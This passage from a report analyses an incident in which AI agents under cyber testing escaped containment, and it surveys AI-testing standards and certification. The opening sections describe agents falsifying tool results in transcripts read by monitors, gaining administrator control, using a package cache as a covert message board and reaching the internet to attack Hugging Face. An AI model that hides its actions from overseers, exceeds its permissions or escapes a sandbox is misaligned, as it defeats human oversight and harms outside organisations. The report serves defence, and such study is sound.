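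The disagreement over records matters more to other testers. OpenAI saw no tampering that changed the logs its graders and monitors read, but METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed. In these cases, an agent had tampered with the software that runs its commands, so the transcript showed a false result or a command that never ran. The falsifications that METR and Redwood found were small, obvious tests, and setting them up left traces in the transcripts. The two groups found no agent that had erased earlier entries, but they could not rule out subtler tampering.

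OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but copying a transcript to a safe computer does not help if the agent falsified the result before the harness recorded it. A tester can detect some falsifications by comparing the transcript with a record made outside the sandbox, such as a network firewall log.

### Why it happened

Shared credentials made the first message board possible and gave the agents a starting point for becoming administrators. Removing the credential after the July outage was sensible but not enough, because agents could use parts of the rebuilt service without logging in. According to JFrog's release notes, cited in ToolsLib (2026), several of the flaws could combine into a critical attack when anonymous access is on. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's list of events includes anonymous requests to the rebuilt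 Artifactory, so the setting was probably on, which would have made the unknown flaws more dangerous.

Artifactory also gave the agents an indirect route to the internet, so the whole test's isolation depended on a large, complicated program that OpenAI had not written and that was built mainly for convenience.

Nobody could have patched the unknown flaws in advance. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) stresses rapid repair, which protects other users of Artifactory but comes too late for a tester whose own agent discovers the flaw. But on 19 July, agents took over the machine running Artifactory through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public.

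Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, partly because different people held different pieces of the evidence. One team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access in May, and the responders to the June alert had also seen the board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem that required fixing a flaw and canceling credentials. The models then resumed the same tasks and still had the same reasons to look for a way out.

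Training had also rewarded the models for this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social network, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Some agents in the July tests came from a model trained while the first board was in use, so wiping the messages could not remove what that model had learned.

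Tasks that no model had solved gave the agents a strong motive to cheat. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This does not prove that impossibility alone drove the agents to the board, because agents given more time to reason were also more likely to join, and an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to use all its time. "Unsolved" also differs from "impossible". ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Both figures can be right if models had obtained some correct flags by other routes.

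The test setup also lacked safeguards that testers could have used without hiding the models' skills. OpenAI's commercial products include instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds, and a tester can keep such instructions while switching off the classifiers. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, the product harness and instructions reduced attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. They don't replace containment, however, because a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left about seven.

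### The new isolation design

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, denied all outgoing connections from the research containers and began requiring microVM sandboxes. It then removed Artifactory from that environment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the pause affected some aspects of training. OpenAI's longer-term design assumes an agent will defeat at least one part of it.

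High-risk or untrusted code must now run in a virtual-machine sandbox. Two separate network layers limit where it can connect, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that takes over its sandbox should still be subject to the second layer's limits. The layers are independent only if no single account can change both, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from altering their own network limits. These controls are necessary because the July agents, after taking over the research cluster, created new public connection points that could have exposed internal systems to the internet.

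OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It no longer allows high-risk code any direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies cached material for particular tasks. That service is now an obvious target, much as Artifactory was, and it will be safe only if an agent that takes it over still cannot reach the internet through it. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the new defences regularly, which should help find such routes to the internet. By late August, some research was slowly resuming, while other work needed further upgrades.

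### Which change would have broken the chain

Most of the proposed changes would have interrupted the attack at some point, but some would have done so much earlier and more reliably than others. These are judgements, because nobody can rerun the attack to test them.

| Point in the chain | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first request for help | Read-only access to packages | No message board in Artifactory, though agents might have found another shared space |
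| 26 May: internet access through Artifactory | A package mirror with no internet connection | Closes this route, whatever flaws the software contains |
| 27 June: alert about scanning | Pause the run until someone has explained the alert | Could have exposed the administrator break-in eight days sooner |
| 7 July: tests resume | Let a supervised agent attack the rebuilt service first | Could have found the remaining route before thousands of agents did |
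| 8 July: internet access regained | A second network layer limiting where Artifactory can connect | Blocks most outside sites, but not an approved site that passes requests on |
| 9 July: control of the virtual machine | A stronger sandbox | Little effect on the Hugging Face attack, because agents were already online |
| 10 July: credentials shared on the board | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, with a rule to pause | Could have stopped the runs before the break-in, if staff had acted on the alert |
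| 19 July: alert about Artifactory | Cut the network and stop all related runs at once | Prevents much of the damage to OpenAI's own cluster, but comes too late for Hugging Face |

Removing Artifactory's internet connection is the strongest of these changes, because it does not depend on anyone predicting a flaw or interpreting an alert correctly. Agents could still have taken over the service, but they would have had to find another way out. The change would probably have been a modest burden for ExploitGym, and a greater one for research that needs a wide or changing range of software.

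Virtual-machine sandboxes, the most visible part of the redesign, would probably have done the least to protect Hugging Face. The agents already ran inside virtual machines, and OpenAI's list of events includes no escape through a hypervisor. A virtual machine around Artifactory might have helped on 19 July, when agents broke out of its container and into the machine it ran on.

Dropping the 198 unsolved tasks would have taken little effort and removed much of the agents' motive for looking for a way out. But the first agents to misuse Artifactory were stuck on ordinary tasks with missing files, and OpenAI says it cannot ensure that every task in a large training run is solvable as intended. It is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. That should reduce the number of agents that look for a way out, but the network still has to contain those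 that do.

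## Choosing a standard to test against

When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, it had no published standard for such tests to check the rebuilt environment against. Companies have several standards to choose from for managing or securing an ordinary AI product, and governments keep starting new projects. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the result a "cacophony". Japan leads a G7 project, the US has run classified benchmarks since June, and a United Nations panel has released its own principles.

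The easiest way to choose a document is by what it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually called EN 304 223, is a European standard on how to secure an AI system. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing. The closest documents on containing test environments are two sets of government advice: *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA in the US, and Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*. All of these are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer makes them binding.

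| What it governs | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI in an organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | In force since December 2023 |
| Securing an AI system | ETSI EN 304 223 | In force since December 2025 |
| Testing an AI system | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview | In force since November 2025 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, on red teaming | In preparation when last checked in August 2026 |
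| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on systems that generate text | Working draft |
| Containing a test environment | *Key Practices* (US) | Guidance, October 2026 |
| | *Securing AI testing environments* (Australia) | Guidance, November 2026 |
| | Irregular's white paper | Promised by August 2026, apparently still unpublished |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's procedures rather than any one product. An organisation must decide which of its AI activities the system covers (clause 4), make its leaders responsible (clause 5), plan for risks (clause 6), provide staff and documentation (clause 7), carry out the plans (clause 8), measure and audit the results (clause 9) and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

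Most decisions about testing come from clause 6. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It then chooses controls to reduce the risks, compares them with the 38 controls in Annex A, and explains in writing why it included or left out each one. Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes.

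One control, A.6.2.4, calls for the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and by what criteria. Others cover monitoring and event logs. Because the organisation sets its own criteria, a company that planned to try 20 hostile prompts a year could in principle meet the standard if it documented its reasons and the auditor accepted them. This flexibility lets one standard serve a hospital, a bank and a games company, but it makes conformity weak evidence of how well any particular agent resists attack.

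Advai (2025), a firm that sells testing services in this area, describes two newer standards that build on it. ISO/IEC 42005 covers identifying the harm an AI system might do to people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit and certify management systems.

### ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223 is more specific about security. ETSI groups its 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life: secure design (principles 1–4), development (5–9), deployment (10), maintenance (11 and 12) and end of life (13). Each principle contains numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, an important difference for testing.

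The standard divides most duties among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed it in their own infrastructure and keep it running. Data custodians control the data it uses. One company can have several roles, so a shop that buys a model and adapts it for its website is both a developer and an operator.

| Provision | Who | What they do | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
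| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before releasing it | Required |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operator | Test before deployment, with the developer's support | Required |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommended |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Share test findings with operators | Recommended |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Required |
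| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again | Recommended |
| 5.2.2-4 | Both | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Required |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then operator | Tell operators about threats that the developer cannot resolve; operators then tell users | Required |

A company can meet every requirement in the ETSI standard without hiring an outside tester. The standard doesn't specify a minimum number of attacks, a testing method or an acceptable failure rate. Its provision on threat modelling names data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data, but it omits prompt injection, which the standard mentions only in its introduction. Operators of AI agents should add prompt injection to their threat models.

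The disclosure provisions help with prompt injection, which developers can't fully fix. They require a developer to warn the operator, who can then limit what the agent is able to do. But no provision requires a developer to warn its competitors, so the standard would not have prevented the case described by Sinha and colleagues, in which Google released models with a flaw that OpenAI had already patched.

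Other provisions fit agents fairly well. Developers and operators must assess the risk of each permission the system holds on other systems and grant only those it needs. They must also write, test and maintain an incident plan. Operators must log system and user actions, but analysing the logs is only recommended.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Adoption does not make it law, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. A company that follows the standard can use it as evidence of good practice, but following it does not necessarily satisfy the AI Act.

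### The ISO/IEC testing series

The 42119 series adapts an older set of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply the older practices and adds detail where AI systems need it.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is a specification dedicated to red teaming. According to its scope, it will define terms, help testers identify risks, objectives and routes of attack, and describe how to plan and carry out an exercise. Sinha and colleagues found no AI red-teaming paper that reported agreeing on rules beforehand, a weakness that following the 29119 process would address. Containment rules would fit naturally into that process's step for preparing the test environment.

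Part 7 is unlikely to give buyers a pass mark. Its scope is "technology-agnostic guidance", which probably means advice general enough to fit both an image classifier and an agent with a shell. The project entered ISO's work programme at stage 20.00 in April 2025, and publication comes at stage 60. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026, so a seller who claims to follow Part 7 can at most be following a draft.

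ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover how to test the quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text, including by red teaming. It builds on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 may well delay Part 8 too.

### NIST's work on testing and agents

Most of NIST's guidance is voluntary, but American buyers often write it into contracts. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is most useful to someone judging whether a published score is meaningful.

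CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, invited views on agent security on 12 January from industry, academics and security specialists. NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, covers protocols that let agents from different vendors work together and ways to test an agent's performance, resilience, security and compliance. Pillsbury expects the initiative may eventually influence procurement and the checks that companies make on their suppliers.

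The *Key Practices* of October 2026 are more concrete. NIST contributed through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. The document covers incidents during training and testing, so it complements the benchmark draft.

### What EU law adds

The EU AI Act imposes two sets of testing duties. One, in Article 15, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, and security means resisting outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

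These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them, partly because the supporting European standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

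The Act doesn't specify how many attacks are enough or who has to carry them out. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they searched properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception will matter less as the number of capable testers grows.

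### A refund agent under three documents

Suppose an online shop buys a model and builds a customer-service agent around it. The agent reads customers' messages and order records, and can refund up to €200 without approval. The agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 15 would not apply. The duties in Article 55 fall on the model's developer. The shop would therefore have to choose its own standard.

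| Document | Evidence the shop would need | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments that cover wrongful refunds; a reasoned list of controls; the shop's own test criteria; internal audit reports | Whether the agent resists any particular attack |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A threat model; a security test before launch; reasons for each permission; action logs; a tested incident plan; a public policy for reporting flaws | How many attacks the agent must withstand, and how often it may fail |
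| *Key Practices* | Written limits on the agent's task; an allowlist where possible; tests of the controls; criteria for recognising an incident; practice drills | Refunds that a customer tricks the agent into making |

The gap in the *Key Practices* exists because NIST, NSA and CISA are concerned with "uninstructed" actions and treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. That definition suits a laboratory worried about an agent that goes beyond its task, but a shop's most likely losses come from dishonest customers. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so the shop would be using them for a different purpose.

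EN 304 223 is the best starting point of the three, because it asks for a test of this system before launch. The shop should then write the missing requirement itself. For example, it could demand that the agent make no forbidden refund in 3,000 attempts using many different attacks. By the rule of three, a clean result would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent and resemble those of real customers. With 10,000 such attempts a month, the expected loss would be at most

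10,000 × 0.1% × €200 = €2,000.

But dishonest customers share tricks that work, and a single trick could push the failure rate far above 0.1%. The refund service therefore needs its own limits outside the model. It might refuse a second refund on the same order, pay only to the original card and stop once refunds reach a daily total. Testers can check each limit by calling the refund service directly.

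The shop can also reduce its risk by launching in stages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC wrote with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, covers this kind of product. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises its main recommendations, which include giving each agent its own identity and as few rights as possible, and starting with lower-risk tasks. The agent might spend its first month only tracking parcels, then suggest refunds for a person to approve, and later issue refunds itself.

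### Rules for containing offensive-cyber tests

No formal standard appears to set specific requirements for containing agents during offensive-cyber tests. EN 304 223 requires developers to keep separate environments for development and tuning, but ETSI's main stated reason is to keep private training data from spreading. The EU Code of Practice comes a little closer. It lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among its defences against insiders, and it counts the models themselves as insiders, but OpenAI's agents were already running inside virtual machines in July.

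The US *Key Practices* are the most detailed public guidance. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, including notifying the government and affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. An open internet connection that staff discover before any agent uses it would probably count as a near-miss.

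Several of the practices correspond closely to failures in the summer's tests:

- Use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. OpenAI's agents shared a lasting package cache and turned it into a message board.
- Give agents clear instructions about their scope and any rules of engagement. AISI's prompt did not explain how agents could use the internet.
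- Assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and flaws.
- Verify and strengthen containment before resuming work. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July without finding every route out.

The practices leave room for interpretation. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any network access the agent needs. A tester who wants open internet access can argue that an allowlist isn't possible. OpenAI might have described its package cache as a monitored gateway, at least before July. None of the technical controls specifies a type of sandbox or a test that a supposedly closed network has to pass.

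Australia's guidance is narrower and fits the problem better. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards, and tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns. But it is voluntary guidance for managers and technical staff.

The UK institute has also favoured advice over rules. On 23 July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance on evaluation from NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes. Two days later, AISI's own agents began taking unsanctioned actions. The isolation section of AISI's Engineering Playbook advises testers to match containment to the risk of the work, which is sensible but depends on judging the risk correctly. In October,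 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute did not want to mandate requirements for developers, but hoped to develop best practice with them that could later inform formal standards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has concentrated on related problems. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February before the incidents, covers the safeguards that developers need against offensive cyber risk. In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The scale considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It would help a red team rank its findings, but it doesn't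 explain how to close a network. The Forum does not appear to have published containment guidance since August.

Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access during pre-release model tests. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would take part and also bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. The paper should be worth reading because few firms have run as many of these tests, but Irregular considers internet access essential to some of its own tests.

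### Whether to write a strict standard now

The best argument for a prescriptive standard is that many of the summer's failures were simple. Testers left networks open, used a company name that matched a real domain, and shared one credential among many agents. A rule against each of these mistakes would stay valid however models develop. A standard would also help prevent misunderstandings between companies, like the one between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access. If the common default had been no access, one of them would have had to request an exception in writing.

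A mandatory minimum would also protect careful testers from rivals who save time by skipping checks, which is tempting when a developer wants results within 72 hours. Some large companies now want binding rules for related work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for government standards on safety and robustness. Neither measure alone would make a test environment secure, and more testing could give agents more chances to escape.

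The case against a strict standard is that experts might write the wrong rules. If they had written one in the spring of 2026, they would quite possibly have prescribed an ordinary virtual machine as the strong option. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had broken out of one. Revising such a rule takes time. ETSI first published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, and the deadline for national adoption of the European standard came 17 months later. During the last six of those months, a model compromised AISI's first practice company network and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

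A fixed rule against internet access could also make some tests less realistic. A tester who has met every item on a list may stop looking for routes that aren't on it.

An alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet make such cases as rigorous as those in older industries. Safety cases can adapt to new models and new kinds of sandbox, but their quality depends on who checks the argument. On 7 July, OpenAI's staff could have cited a rebuilt service, blocked functions and three failed attempts to reach the internet as evidence of safety, and an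 outside reviewer might well have accepted it.

The objections are convincing for rules about sandbox technology, which should stay in guidance that its publishers can revise every few months, but they are much weaker for basic checks. A short standard could require testers to probe every outbound path before each run, keep working credentials for real services out of the sandbox, give one person the authority to stop the test, and tell affected organisations promptly. None of these requirements depends on which hypervisor is currently strongest. Tests that need internet access could still go ahead if somebody outside the testing team approved the reasons and the monitoring.

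A buyer can make the US *Key Practices* binding by contract without waiting for a standards body. The contract can replace each "where possible" with a definite rule, such as "no internet access without the customer's written consent", and require the tester to hand over the results of the network probe before the first run.

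## Judging certificates and accredited testers

Few buyers can check for themselves whether a vendor or tester follows a standard, so many ask for a certificate instead. Usually, a certifier checks the applicant against the standard, and an accreditor checks the certifier.

UKAS is the UK accreditor for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, the national standards body, also sells certification, and in November 2025 it announced that UKAS had assessed it and accredited it to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (BSI, 2025). Five months later, BSI announced that it had certified Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy (BSI, 2026). A customer who trusts UKAS now has some reason to trust Sekuro's certificate without auditing either Sekuro or BSI. But however carefully UKAS and BSI work, the customer can infer at most that Sekuro meets the standard's requirements.

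### What a certificate covers

| Who or what holds it | Example | What a buyer can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation, for its management | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | It has procedures for handling AI risks, and an auditor found that it follows them | Whether any of its products resists attack |
| A product | A certificate for one version of an agent | That version met the stated requirements in the configuration tested | How a later version behaves, or the same version with different tools |
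| A testing firm | Accreditation by UKAS or CREST | The firm has suitable staff and methods for the work in its scope | Whether it did a good job on a particular test |
| A person | A testing qualification | That person passed an exam | Whether that person will do the work |

It is easy to mistake one kind of certificate for another. BSI's own account of the Sekuro audit mentions leadership, risk management and coordination between teams. Sekuro's head of risk said that the certificate reinforced the company's commitment to "responsible AI governance, security and enterprise-grade reliability", which a customer might take to mean that Sekuro's AI systems withstand attacks.

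A testing laboratory's accreditation covers only specified activities. A UKAS certificate confirms technical competence "for a defined scope", which a separate schedule sets out. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accountancy firm KPMG lists security testing of IT products and systems, the method, and the places where KPMG may do the work. A buyer who wants an AI agent tested should check that the laboratory's schedule lists agent testing.

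Qualifications for individuals vary considerably in depth. BCS's *ISTQB® Certified Tester Foundation Level* describes an AI testing certificate that is open to testers but also suits project managers who want a basic understanding. CREST, an international non-profit body for the security industry, sets professional exams for individuals and assesses firms separately, according to Counter Terror Business' *CREST*. An accredited firm may still send its least experienced employee, so a contract should name the testers.

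### ISO/IEC 42006 and the auditors

BSI and others began certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001 before any standard set specific requirements for the auditors, so two companies could hold certificates that looked the same after very different audits. When ISO/IEC 42006 set those requirements in July 2025, BSI (2025) said the new standard would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance, qualified auditors were scarce, and many of the services came from AI developers, which raised doubts about their independence.

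BSI has an interest in the matter because it sells copies of the standard, convened British experts who helped write it, and competes with the unchecked providers for customers. But Singapore's economic development agency, EDB (2026), describes a similar problem. It reports that buyers there struggle to identify capable AI testing firms because nobody has clearly defined what a qualified one is.

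ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the use of outside experts and the wording of certificates. It also sets rules for how long an audit should take, which matter because a certifier competing on price can easily save money by spending fewer days on site. After the first audit, the certifier carries out surveillance activities and special audits and, if necessary, suspends or withdraws the certificate.

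The competence rules respond to the difficulty of assembling the expertise an audit needs. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that an audit team needs technical, legal, ethical and industry knowledge as well as auditing skills, and that one person rarely has them all.

ICAEW also warns that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering every kind of AI audit. It applies only to audits of a management system against ISO/IEC 42001, so it is not evidence that a red-teaming firm can attack an agent competently. Buyers should also check the date of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because one issued before July 2025 comes from an audit that predates ISO/IEC 42006, although the certifier may have met the new requirements since.

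### CREST's two schemes

CREST opened two AI schemes within a month of each other in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse. One is for penetration testers who use AI in their work, and the other is for firms that test AI systems.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 28 July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Question for the assessor | Does the firm use AI responsibly when it tests a client's systems? | Can the firm test a client's AI system? |
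| Requirements | Governance, oversight and transparency in the firm's use of AI; controls that keep professional judgement and quality in AI-assisted tests | Technical expertise, competent staff, methods, governance, quality controls, tools, ways of identifying AI-specific risks, and evidence for conclusions |
| First group | Ten firms | Four firms |

Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, explains that the July scheme adds rules on responsible AI use to CREST's general requirements for companies (Domain 7) and rules for AI-enabled work to its penetration-testing standard (Annex B). CREST had found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of providers of threat-led tests, which imitate particular real attackers, use AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy.

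The scheme is optional, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and discipline processes. The magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that ten firms had passed by early September, including ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and Thoropass. Ten approvals in about five weeks suggest that the module adds fairly little work for firms CREST had already assessed, although some may have prepared in advance.

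The August scheme is the relevant one for buyers of red-team exercises. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it covers the whole system, including prompts, memory, data sources, tools and any other systems that the AI's output affects. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists the first four firms, which passed in November: Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both from the UK), and Swarmnetics (from Singapore). None of the four was in the July scheme's first group, so a buyer can't assume that a firm with one accreditation also has the other.

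Some buyers need both schemes because a tester may use its own AI agent to attack a customer's chatbot. That agent could go outside the scope of the test, as the UK institute's agents did. The August scheme covers whether the tester understands the chatbot, and the July scheme covers whether people supervise the tester's agent.

Tarre's list of assessed areas doesn't include containment of a system under test. The incidents in Irregular's tests came from an open network, not from a lack of hacking skill, so a firm with the same network fault might well pass an assessment of its expertise and methods. A buyer should ask for the network checks separately.

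### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore's programme, AI TAP, belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital regulator. The minister for digital development announced it on 18 May 2026, with a launch due by the end of the third quarter. It started on 14 October, two weeks late. The foundation accredited five firms at the launch: Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and the Singapore arm of PwC, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

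To accredit a firm, the AI Verify Foundation checks the particular testing services that the firm claims to offer against published guidelines. It also checks the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months and is free, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

According to the page, accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system tested by an accredited firm is safe. An assessment applies to an agreed scope at one point in time. It excludes later changes, new kinds of risk and problems that arise when the customer connects the system to third-party software. These exclusions are significant for an agent, because its danger comes largely from its connections.

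Accreditation also does not cover every kind of AI system. The foundation's example of a guideline is IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models, such as chatbots. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA released a separate kit for agents on the same day it announced the five firms. The firms may have experience with agents, but a buyer should confirm that the foundation accredited them for agent testing.

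AI TAP and CREST's schemes involve a shorter chain of organisations than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because the body that assesses the testers also helps to set the criteria. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) describes Singapore's separate programme for management-system certification. "Accredited in Singapore" could therefore refer to that programme or to AI TAP.

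### Is certification worth having?

The main economic argument for certification is that it saves buyers from repeating the same checks. Before CREST's August scheme, companies had no independent way to verify that a tester understood AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. Suppose 50 companies each consider the same four testers, and a proper check of one tester takes three days. Together they spend 50 × 4 × 3 = 600 days. An accreditor can check all four just as thoroughly in 12 days and publish the results.

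Accreditation also sets a minimum standard. A firm with no documented method or experienced staff should fail, and CREST can discipline a firm that stops following the rules. But the standard doesn't help a buyer choose among the firms that meet it, and Gray Swan's competitions suggest that skill at attacking AI varies widely. An accreditor could measure that skill by giving every applicant the same agent with 20 planted flaws and publishing how many each one finds. Neither Tarre's list nor the AI Verify Foundation's published criteria mention such a test.

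The most serious objection is that the product changes after the test. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate runs for three years, and the certifier normally carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year. A vendor that replaces its agent's model every two months will go through six versions between annual audits. These audits can show whether the vendor still follows its own retesting procedure, but not how each version behaves under attack.

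Retesting after every significant change is better but costs more. The tester can reduce the cost by automating the original attacks and rerunning them on each version. Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI have promoted an automated, repeatable framework meant for ongoing assessment instead of one-time certification, as techtouchasia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026) reports. Resaro sells AI testing and would benefit from more frequent tests, but the argument for ongoing assessment is sound. Someone still has to add new attacks, because rerunning the old ones shows only whether those still work.

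Critics also object that a management certificate provides little evidence of resistance to attack. This is true, and better auditors wouldn't change it, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own test criteria. The remedy is a narrow scope statement that names the activity an auditor examined without implying that the audit covered more. A management certificate still has some value to a buyer as evidence that the vendor has assigned responsibility for AI risks and has a process for correcting failures, which will matter when somebody reports a flaw.

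Applicants usually pay certifiers, so a certifier with a reputation for failing people may lose business. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to sell advice on the management systems they certify, and accreditors can suspend certifiers that break the rules. Singapore's programme charges no application fees, but the foundation also wants the testing industry to grow and offers accredited firms introductions to customers. CREST is both an accreditor and a trade association for the firms it assesses. These arrangements are a reason to value schemes that publish their criteria and suspensions, but not proof that anyone has lowered a standard. Testers also have conflicts of interest, which depend on who hires them.

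On balance, accreditation is a sensible way to shortlist testers, but a certificate is a poor reason to skip testing the product, particularly if it is an agent with access to money or personal data.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

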